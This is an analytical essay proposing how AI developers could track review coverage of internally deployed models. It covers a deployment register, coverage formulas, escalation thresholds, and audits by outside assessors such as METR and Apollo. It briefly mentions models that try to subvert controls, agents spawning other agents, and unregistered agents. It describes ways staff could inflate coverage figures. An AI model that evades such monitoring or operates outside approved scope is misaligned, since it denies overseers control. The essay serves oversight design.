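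The guidance is a limited precedent because it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider novel and fast-changing. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about these models. The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. Banks' experience suggests that a large organisation can maintain a model inventory, but AI systems that start copies of themselves or change every day may be harder to track than a bank's credit models.

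A developer's register could have these fields.

| Field | What staff record |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Snapshot, safeguards, tools and permissions |
| Users or workload | A staff team, partner group, share of the public or type of automated work |
| Access | Number of people who can use the model, retrain it or reach its weights |
| Dates | First use, each change and last use |
| Exposure | Amount of use each week |
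| Review | Depth required, depth completed, signatory, date, limits and expiry |
| Lineage | Earlier models that helped to build this one |
| Owner | The person who can stop the use |

The access field follows Delaney and colleagues, who recommend approximate counts of employees and contractors at each level, plus the number who can use versions with weaker safeguards. They include access to the weights of retired but highly capable models. A retired model has no exposure, so it cannot change a coverage percentage, but someone could still steal it. Its entry should therefore stay in the register until staff delete the weights.

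The register should also include public models that staff use for sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment to include any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the developer, even if outsiders can use it too, though most definitions exclude public models. Privileged tasks include AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. If staff use a public chatbot model to grade its successor, for example, the public model's pre-launch review probably did not consider what would happen if the grades were wrong.

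Coverage can be overstated if a company's register lists only the deployments that its policy requires it to review. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, applies its risk process to internal models only in some cases, so a register with the same scope could show 100% coverage while leaving out most internal use. Banks identify minor models and watch for conditions that would make them important. An AI developer could do the same by recording a short, signed decision that a low-risk use needs no further review.

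Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when staff build an inventory and reconcile it with what is running, but they did not estimate that cost. They also considered asking companies to disclose how many internal deployments were active and how long each had lasted, but gave this lower priority than disclosing what the models do and how staff monitor them. That may be right for disclosure to outsiders, but a board needs both figures because staff cannot calculate coverage by count without the number of active deployments, or review lag without knowing how long each has lasted.

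### What counts as one entry

Each entry in the register should pair a configuration with a group of users or an automated workload. A coding agent used by 50 web developers and the same agent used by the team that runs the training clusters should have separate entries, because a mistake by the agent on the clusters could damage the next model. If the register had one entry per model, approving the web developers' use would make the cluster team's use count as covered too.

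For automated research, the entry could be a type of work with fixed limits, such as "diagnosing failed training runs, with up to 100 agents and no internet access". The entry would also cover agents started by other agents, as long as they stayed within those limits. If an agent gained internet access, the review would no longer cover its work. With entries defined this way, staff could count agent-hours without deciding whether a request that led to 50 experiments was one deployment or 50.

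This could produce hundreds of entries, but not every entry needs its own full review. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. Delaney and colleagues likewise think that a report on the highest-risk model is enough if it explains why the argument extends to similar ones. Both proposals concern reports, but reviewers could also cover similar entries together, as long as the entries stay separate. If one review covers five entries and engineers then give one of them new permissions, only that entry loses its coverage.

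Staff still have to list everything first. Without a register, a developer cannot be sure which of its internal models has the highest risk.

### What counts as a review

A review should count towards coverage once someone with the necessary authority has approved a configuration for a specified group or workload, based on evidence about the configuration and that group or workload. The bank guidance calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. A research director who is waiting to use the model has the expertise and standing but may lack the independence.

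Some reviews end without approval. If reviewers ask for stronger protections, as OpenAI's advisory group can, coverage should begin only when those protections are working. If reviewers approve a pilot for 50 people but 80 use the model, use by the other 30 is uncovered.

Reviews also differ in depth. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, developers following the EU's Code of Practice run lighter evaluations at certain trigger points, then a full assessment before placing a model on the market and another before updating its Model Report. If the company's rules require a full assessment and staff have finished only a light one, the entry should stay marked as uncovered.

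A company may have a good reason to use a model before its review is complete, such as repairing a security flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Under US guidance, banks normally validate a model before first use, but may use it earlier if the need is urgent. In that case, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. An AI developer could record such use as provisional and report it separately, so that the board sees the exception and the reason for it.

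Reviewing a deployment is different from reviewing its output. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of changes to their training systems a human expert checks. The board should see that figure too, but review coverage should not include it, because an engineer can read every line an agent writes without anyone having decided whether the agent should be able to edit those files.

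### When a review expires

An approval needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner. The most detailed public rules on this are in an April 2026 guide by Delaney and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The guide, which includes a decision tree with three questions, covers risk reports to regulators on internal AI use, but a company could use nearly the same logic to decide when an approval lapses.

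| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system pose a higher risk than every model the developer has released? | Go to the next question | No report beyond existing legal duties |
| Has something invalidated the last safety case, or is there none? | Send an update within 14 days | Go to the next question |
| Have three months passed since the last report? | Send a quarterly report | No report yet |

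The scope test comes first. A system is in scope if it is more capable than the developer's public models, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A model that reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read would meet the third condition. Minor changes, such as a revised standing instruction, a bug fix or one new tool, do not bring a system into scope on their own.

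The second question concerns the safety case for internal use. Delaney and colleagues build this case from means, motive and opportunity, and apply all three to the model and to employees who might misuse it. Means are the abilities needed to cause harm, motive is the inclination to do so, and opportunity is the chance to do so undetected. The developer needs a new safety case if the risk from any of the three has risen since the last report, and should also write one after a serious, unforeseen incident. The developer sends a comprehensive update if the old case has largely failed, or a targeted one if only part of it has.

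The quarterly report is a backstop in case many small changes together make a system much riskier. If little has changed, the report can mostly repeat the previous one, and staff can reuse recent test results that are still valid.

The same three factors can help reviewers choose an expiry date. Delaney and colleagues expect that, as models improve, arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm will weaken soonest. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when testers regularly attack the access controls and monitoring. So an approval that relies on a model's poor hacking ability could expire when substantial further training produces a new snapshot, while one that relies on isolation could expire 90 days after testers last tried to break that isolation.

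The scope test can miss models that are given more access. Suppose a company lets a public model, with all its usual safeguards, change the company's security settings. The model is no more capable than before and its training is the same, so it meets none of the three listed conditions. Delaney and colleagues probably do not intend to exclude it, since their definition of internal use includes public models with expanded access, but a hurried employee working through the list could do so. The exception for one new tool has a similar weakness, because that tool might connect an agent to the internet.

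Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every new privileged use, even if they believe the old safety case covers it. The Federal Reserve describes further analysis as sound practice when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose. Any new privileged task in an AI developer's register, or any permission beyond the approved list, should likewise require a new decision. A reviewer might need only ten minutes to decide on a small extension.

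Developers also have to review a model before putting it into use, and can then take the 14 days to write up the review and send it. Anthropic's staff received Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the 14 days had started then, the report would have been due on 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic published its account of the model. The earlier date would have helped regulators, but employees would still have used the model for two weeks before the report was due.

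Anthropic has since partly closed the gap that allowed it to leave Mythos Preview out of its February Risk Report. Under the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly higher risks, from misalignment or automated research, than models it has already analysed in public. Its regular reports, due every three to six months, must cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must also discuss whether decisions to deploy riskier models internally between reports still appear reasonable. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, so the company could take months to reach one and still publish on time. The register should therefore record both the date of first use and the date of the determination.

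Fixed deadlines can lead to rushed work. In a public history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It explained that the delay had allowed better testing, and it lengthened the interval to six months. If an approval lasts 90 days and the next one comes on day 93, the configuration had a valid review for 90 of 93 days, or 97%. Counting days in this way records the lapse but distinguishes it from a quarter with no review.

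### The formulas

Staff need a common unit before they can add up different kinds of use. Charnock and colleagues suggest three for comparing internal use: computing operations, hours of processor time, or tokens (small pieces of text). Any of these is better than counting sessions. For example, a million chats of 2,000 tokens each use two billion tokens in total, and so do 1,000 agent runs of two million tokens each. The agent runs account for half of the tokens but only 0.1% of the sessions.

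Tokens are simple to count, but a token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model. Counting computing operations accounts for model size, but it would make an efficient new model look less used than a wasteful old one. Neither problem is serious if the company always uses the same unit. For training runs, staff should count the model's input and output while it attempts tasks, and exclude the computation used to update its weights.

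| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage by count | Entries reviewed before first use ÷ all entries in use |
| Coverage by exposure | Exposure under a valid review ÷ total exposure |
| Coverage by risk-weighted exposure | Sum of (weight × exposure under a valid review) ÷ sum of (weight × total exposure) |
| Review lag | Date the review was completed − date of first use, or zero if the review came first |

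If entry *i* has total exposure *eᵢ*, exposure *cᵢ* under a valid review, and risk weight *wᵢ*, then risk-weighted coverage is Σ*wᵢcᵢ* / Σ*wᵢeᵢ*. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and the formula gives coverage by exposure.

Banks combine similar information when they assess a model's materiality, or how much it matters. Under the US guidance, materiality depends on the model's exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio the model affects, and on its purpose, which is a matter of judgement. In review coverage, the risk weight corresponds to purpose. It reflects how much harm a unit of use could do, given the model's safeguards, permissions and task.

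### A worked example

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer uses six configurations at a steady rate for 90 days, with a total exposure of 100 units. The weights range from 1, for use with public safeguards and ordinary permissions, to 5, for automated research and for a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual refusals.

| Use | Exposure | Weight | Review completed | Covered exposure | Weighted: covered / total |
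|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 50 | 1 | Before first use | 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Staff coding agent | 18 | 3 | Day 30 | 12 | 36 / 54 |
| Automated research | 20 | 5 | None | 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Helpful-only model | 2 | 5 | Before first use | 2 | 10 / 10 |
| Partner access | 4 | 3 | Before first use | 4 | 12 / 12 |
| Small rollout | 6 | 1 | None | 0 | 0 / 6 |
| Total | 100 | | | 68 | 108 / 232 |

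The staff coding agent had a valid review for the last 60 of 90 days, so two-thirds of its 18 units count as covered. The company treats a rollout as a launch only when it reaches everyone, so the public model is its only launch.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Launch-based coverage | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Coverage by count, before first use | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Coverage by exposure | 68 of 100, or 68% |
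| Coverage by risk-weighted exposure | 108 of 232, or 47% |

All four results are correct, but they would create different incentives for what the company does next. Suppose reviewers have time for only one more review before first use. Reviewing either the small rollout or automated research would raise coverage by count to 67%. Risk-weighted coverage would rise to 49% if they reviewed the rollout and to 90% if they reviewed automated research. If the board judged the team by count, the team would have an incentive to choose the easier review.

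The public model makes up half of all exposure, so its review raises every total. Without the public model, coverage is 36% by exposure and 32% by risk-weighted exposure. If public use doubled and nothing else changed, coverage including the public model would rise to 79% and 56% without any new review. The board should therefore see coverage of public use separately from coverage of everything else.

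A quarterly average also hides changes within the quarter. Risk-weighted coverage was 31% in the first 30 days and 54% after reviewers approved the staff coding agent. With monthly figures, the board would have seen that coverage was poor at the start and stopped improving after day 30.

Average review lag can also mislead if it covers only completed reviews. The lag was zero for three configurations and 30 days for the staff coding agent, which gives an average of 7.5 days. Automated research and the small rollout had each gone 90 days without a review, and including them raises the average to 35 days. The most useful figure for the board is the longest lag that is still open, because someone can still stop that use.

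### How much depends on the weights

The weights of 1, 3 and 5 are judgements and are not based on data. A weight of 5 means the board is as concerned about one unit of automated research as about five units of public use. Some directors might choose a weight of 2 and others 50. The next table changes only the weight for automated research.

| Weight for automated research | Risk-weighted coverage |
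|---|---|
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 20% |

The weight for automated research has a large effect on the result because automated research is the biggest unreviewed use. The staff coding agent's weight has a much smaller effect because reviewers covered most of its use. Lowering that weight from 3 to 1 reduces the result from 47% to 43%, and raising it to 5 increases the result to 49%.

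Giving a higher weight to a use that already has a review raises risk-weighted coverage without making the company any safer. For example, if the board became more worried about the helpful-only model and raised its weight to 50, risk-weighted coverage would rise to 61%.

Some conclusions hold across a wide range of weights. With the other weights fixed, risk-weighted coverage is below the unweighted 68% whenever automated research has a weight above about 1.3. If a director thinks that agents with access to training systems are at least 50% riskier per unit than the public chatbot, then 68% overstates coverage. Automated research is also the best area to review next at every weight in the table.

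The board could therefore report a range, such as 33% to 56% for weights between 10 and 3, and fix the weights before the quarter begins. It could ask several experts to set the weights independently, much as Campos and colleagues would survey experts to link benchmark scores to the probability of harm. The experts' disagreement would suggest how wide the range should be.

All these percentages assume that harm grows in proportion to use, and weights cannot fix that. If reviewers had never looked at the helpful-only model, coverage by exposure would have dropped from 68% to 66%, and risk-weighted coverage from 47% to 42%. Directors might not notice either change, yet one employee could do serious harm with that model in a few hours. The most dangerous configurations need a separate rule that applies however little anyone uses them.

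### Data that developers already hold

Much of the information for the register probably already exists in systems that developers built for other reasons. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies would need to do to track 14 measures of how far they have automated their research. Several of these measures use the same data as review coverage.

| Register field | Where the data probably is | What is missing |
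|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Records of computing power, kept for costs and planning | Labels for the type of work |
| Permissions | Access controls for AI agents | One list across all teams |
| Review and signatory | Approval process for major decisions, such as training runs | A link to the exact configuration |
| Number of users | Staff accounts and login records | Counts by level of access |

The computing records are the most valuable. Developers have to reserve hardware months ahead for large training runs, so Chan and colleagues think they are likely to track computing power meticulously. Labelling the work is harder, so they suggest software that tags each job when someone submits it to a computing cluster, and a second program that sorts the logs of internal agents and chats. OpenAI must already be able to count one kind of work, because it reported in March that it monitored 99.9%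 of its internal coding traffic.

Permissions are easy to list but may not match what happens in practice. Chan and colleagues warn that managers may grant exceptions freely, or that human approval may be a formality. The register should therefore take permissions from the access-control system, since a policy document shows only the intended permissions. Delaney and colleagues would also have the register record whether a model can increase its own access and how much of its code goes into production without a person checking it.

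Anthropic's policy includes plans for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. The plans are for when AI can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams. Logs that complete would let staff calculate exposure directly, but staff would still have to link them to the review records to see which uses someone had approved.

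Figures from different companies will be hard to compare. Chan and colleagues point out that developers organise their research differently and may sort the same activity into different categories. For example, one company could label work "evaluation" that another would label "research". A board can still follow its own company's coverage over time if the categories stay the same.

### Proposed indicators and escalation rules

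Risk-weighted coverage could be a key risk indicator, but it needs a threshold and a consequence for crossing it. Campos and colleagues want development to halt when controls fall short, a named person to be responsible for each risk, the board to oversee senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit function to challenge both. The rules in this table are similar proposals, and no developer is known to use them.

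| Proposed indicator | Proposed threshold | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with the highest risk weight in use without a valid review | None | The owner stops the use at once. One named executive can allow it for up to seven days and must tell the board |
| Risk-weighted coverage over the past 30 days, excluding public use | 80% | Below this, the head of safety gives the board a dated plan to close the gap |
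| Longest open review lag | 14 and 30 days | On day 14 the case goes to a named executive. On day 30 the use stops until the review is complete |
| Exposure that matches no entry in the register | 1% | Staff identify the use within a week or stop it |

No research supports these exact numbers. The 14 and 30 days come from deadlines for publishing or sending reports set by Delaney and colleagues and by Anthropic. The 80% and 1% are starting points. A developer could run the rules for a quarter without enforcing them, see how often each would have applied, and set thresholds it is willing to keep.

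The first rule deals with the helpful-only problem because it does not take exposure into account. The last rule guards against gaps in the other three, whose figures omit any use missing from the register. It needs a second source of data, such as the computing records, because staff cannot find missing entries by reading the register.

In the worked example, the first rule would have stopped automated research on day 1. Suppose the review of that use finished on day 30, the same day the staff coding agent was approved. Automated research would then have run for the remaining 60 days with a valid review. The small rollout would have stopped on day 30 with no review. Risk-weighted coverage for the quarter would have been 90% instead of 47%, or 86% excluding the public model. Also excluding that model, coverage in the first 30 days would have been 27%, so the head of safety would also have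 had to give the board a plan.

The company would have lost a third of its automated research and two-thirds of its small rollout. Both losses matter, and research leaders would object to them. Most of the delay came from the 30-day review, so the company could have avoided much of it by starting the review while it was still building the agents.

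## How coverage figures can mislead, and how to check them

A rule that stops work when coverage falls too low gives research teams a reason to raise the figure, which they can do without reviewing more work. In the worked example, risk-weighted coverage for the quarter was 47%, mostly because nobody had reviewed automated research. The table shows the coverage the same company could have reported without reviewing that research properly.

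| What the company does with automated research | Reported coverage | How an auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Records it accurately as unreviewed | 47% | No problem to find |
| Labels half of it as experiments that need no review | 59% | Trace where the output went |
| Puts it in the same entry as the staff coding agent, which reviewers approved on day 30 | 75% | Compare permissions within each entry |
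| Leaves it out of the register | 82% | Compare the register with computing and access records |
| Approves it on the first day after an hour's meeting | 90% | Repeat a sample of completed reviews |

Some of these errors can happen without dishonesty, but they still make the figure wrong. A busy team may forget to register an agent, or call its work an experiment because it began as one.

### Checking the register

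An auditor should compare the register with other records. Computing records can reveal jobs that are missing from the register. Register entries with no matching job also need an explanation, because the model may be running somewhere the computing records do not cover, such as an employee's own machine or a contractor's cloud account. Access records can also show people who could use a model but have not yet done so, and any stored copies of its weights.

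The auditor should extract these records directly, because a list of jobs supplied by the research team could omit the same jobs as the register. Suppose the register accounts for 9,700 agent-hours and shows 90% of them as covered, but the computing system logged 10,000. Until someone identifies the other 300 hours, the company can only be sure that 87% of the logged hours were covered.

Labels are harder to check, because a job can start as an experiment and become part of the company's operations within days. The best evidence is what happened to the output. An auditor could pick 50 jobs labelled as experiments and check whether any of the code went into the company's main codebase or any of the data was used to train another model. A label may have been right when it was applied, so the team should change it when someone first relies on the output. If many labels are months out of date,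 the company is probably using "experiment" to avoid review.

When one entry covers several agents, the auditor can list each agent's tools and permissions and check whether the reviewers had evidence about the most powerful agent. If they did not, that agent needs its own entry and counts as uncovered until someone reviews it.

### Checking the reviews

The length of a review is a poor guide to its quality. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview involved about a dozen assessments, while most of a month-long review could be time spent waiting for a meeting. A more useful check is to give a second reviewer the same evidence, without the first reviewer's conclusion, and see whether they reach the same decision.

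An auditor can check a random sample of reviews instead of repeating them all. Suppose a company has completed 200 reviews and ten of them lack adequate evidence. A random sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 50 has a 95% chance. The auditor should take extra samples from the riskiest uses, where a poor review matters most.

Coverage figures can mislead if they treat missing information as a negative answer, for example if staff assume that a job with no label needs no review. Anthropic made this mistake with one missing answer when it summarized a staff survey for its February Risk Report. The report relied on that survey, which also had a small sample and coarse answer options, to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed this section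 in May and found that the report's evidence did not support the conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

The board also needs to know whether reviews change anything. Staff should record how many proposals reviewers refused, approved with conditions or approved without conditions, and how many the teams withdrew. If one proposal in ten deserved an objection, the chance of 40 in a row deserving none would be about 1.5%, so 40 straight approvals without conditions would be a reason to examine the reviews more closely.

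Few or no refusals would not prove that the reviewers were careless. Teams may have learned the rules and fixed their proposals beforehand, which is a good result, so the record should include changes made before and during review. A target for refusals would be a mistake because reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless proposals. An auditor could instead submit a test proposal with a serious flaw, such as an agent with an undeclared internet connection, and see whether the reviewers notice. The auditor could also check access records to see whether refused uses stayed off and approved ones kept to their limits.

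### Internal audit

The people who run the reviews should not check their own work. Most listed companies and banks have an internal audit team that independently examines their controls and reports to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe how AI developers could set one up. They found little evidence that outside assurance covered the developers' organisational controls as well as specific technical claims, and noted that it mostly left out internal use before release. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign someone to assess their risk management and report to the board, but lets them choose who that is.

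The paper divides the possible scope of an audit into three levels. Model-level audits test the model and its safeguards directly. They need scarce specialists, can delay releases, and go out of date quickly as models and attacks change. System-level audits examine access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits check whether the right people made decisions with the right information, and are the cheapest of the three.

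A company that audited only governance could easily miss a false coverage figure. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident-handling procedures but suffered a large data breach in 2017, when attackers used known vulnerabilities it had not patched. An AI developer could likewise have a signature for every review and still have an unregistered agent on its training cluster. A coverage audit therefore needs to work at the governance, system and model levels, because comparing the register with computing records is system-level work and repeating a review may require model-level tests.

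A company can staff the function with employees, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that the company can check itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, though less so if it also sells the company consultancy or software, and it would need secrets that a frontier developer may be unwilling to share.

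Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement offers the best balance, with an internal head of audit who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors, while outsiders rely on checked answers to their questions. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk largely in this way. But an outsider who sees only answers has to trust whoever wrote them, so at least one person on the audit team needs to see the logs.

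Annual audits are the professional norm for high-risk areas, but the paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three generations. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. One begun the day Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview would have finished no earlier than the day Anthropic announced the model. Quarterly audits are possible but place a heavy burden on the teams who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest them for the highest-risk areas or after serious incidents.

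The paper's remaining option is continuous auditing, in which software checks for problems as they arise. It suits comparing the register with the computing records, which a program could do every night. People could then sample reviews every quarter and examine the decision-making process once a year.

The auditors' access matters as much as their timetable. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

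- organisation charts and policies
- internal reports and designs of controls
- interviews, incident records and test results
- technical material such as logs, code and monitoring systems

Someone who sees only policies and internal reports can confirm that a register exists but not that it is complete. To reduce the risk of leaks, the paper proposes tiered access, clean rooms (controlled environments for examining sensitive material), and limits on how long and how quickly auditors can use the data. It does not test these measures at a working AI company.

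### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outsiders have begun to get some of this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the four organisations that signed agreements in November 2026: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which each examine something different.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Possible use in checking coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls in training, tests and internal use | Could reveal failures in uses that reviewers had approved |
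| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Could reveal what tests and monitors missed in one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Could show whether completed reviews had good evidence |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults |

None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI's list of deployments is complete. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but it can't tell from that run how many others went unreviewed.

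*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of access for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one internal-only model, records of earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

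The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, so the public will not see the part of the work most relevant to use before launch. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. The pilot could therefore let directors check what managers tell them, even if outsiders learn much less.

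Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such conditions and limits as essential to the pilot. Even so, if an engineer mentioned that an agent had been running unregistered for weeks, the public might learn only that Apollo could not confirm something.

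*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's general principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it creates a problem for a coverage figure, because the company could add the missing entries and let the assessor publish only the corrected percentage. The assessor should publish both the original figure and the corrected one.

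The safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) share Mowshowitz's complaint about limited access, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. This matters for coverage because an employee could look for work that nobody had thought to show the assessors.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

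The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, could lead to a broader check. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

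The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they know what the auditors must check. If the standards require a complete list of models in use, including internal ones, the auditors could test coverage directly. If the standards require only a documented review process, an auditor could approve a company whose process misses most of its internal use.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of how it keeps its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But the assessments would be a poor substitute for an audit of controls, because Apollo and METR mainly examine how particular models behave. An auditor would need to find out whether the company knows about every model and who approved its use.

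### What METR's work at Anthropic added

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much an outside check can add and where the company can stop it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

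METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The direction of the change is therefore better supported than its size.

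*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR learned when unreleased models became available to most employees, which outsiders normally never see, so it could place those models on the same timeline as public ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) puts the estimate of research speed at about 1.7 before the recent internal models are included and 1.9 with them. Someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Leaving out internal models distorts a launch-based record of reviews in the same way.

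The access also let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa describes it, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. By Brinsa's account, METR suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

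METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended filing to US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so the filing does not settle whether METR was right about July.

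Anthropic's public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers a "no" when the private report's answer was "possibly". A company could do the same with coverage by reporting that it met an 80% minimum when its own estimates ranged from 70% to 81%. An auditor who sees the range can insist that the board see it too.

### Where the outside check stopped

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's publications, and it removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen and tell readers where a redaction mattered, but readers cannot check the reasoning that depended on the redacted evidence.

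Anthropic could also refuse requests during the work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that split. The check was probably the part of the planned work closest to a coverage audit, which would also require sorting computing power by type of work.

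METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if its staff are honest.

Outside studies of internal use do not always involve this much secrecy. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The later study was about how quickly Anthropic could build better models, and detailed answers could help a competitor. Auditors checking coverage would mostly ask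 which models were in use and who had approved them, so they should be able to publish more of their evidence.

### Anthropic's position

Anthropic broadly accepts METR's conclusions. Liam Byrne, who chairs the parliamentary committee that published *Guardrails for growth*, asked the company to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company had removed commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

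Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access and letting it publish conclusions less reassuring than the company's own August report. Its reason for the redactions is also consistent with its public concern about the speed of AI progress, since publishing faster training methods could speed up that progress. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how many were made for each reason.

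A third party could check the confidential evidence without making it public. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with the UK AI Security Institute. If the institute could read the full METR report, it could tell the committee whether the confidential evidence supported the published conclusions. Anthropic has not offered this access, but such a check would answer the committee's main question without giving competitors anything they could use.

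### Objections to counting

Research leaders may object that this much checking takes time from research. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits are too frequent. A company can reduce the burden by matching the depth of each review to the risk.

Suppose a developer has 60 configurations and a full review takes 15 staff-days. Fully reviewing all 60 would take 900 staff-days. If five need a full review, 15 need three staff-days each and 40 need only a two-hour decision, the total falls to about 130. The saving depends on putting each configuration in the right tier, and teams in a hurry will prefer the two-hour tier, so auditors should sample it as well, even though most of its entries will be harmless.

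The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing coverage figures than to calculating them. The number of agent-hours a company spends on each type of research could reveal its plans. A percentage reveals less, and GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. The board could see the full register, a regulator could receive the totals in confidence, and the public could see percentages with an auditor's statement that the underlying totals were complete. The register needs the same protection as other sensitive research records, and most auditors would need to see only part of it.

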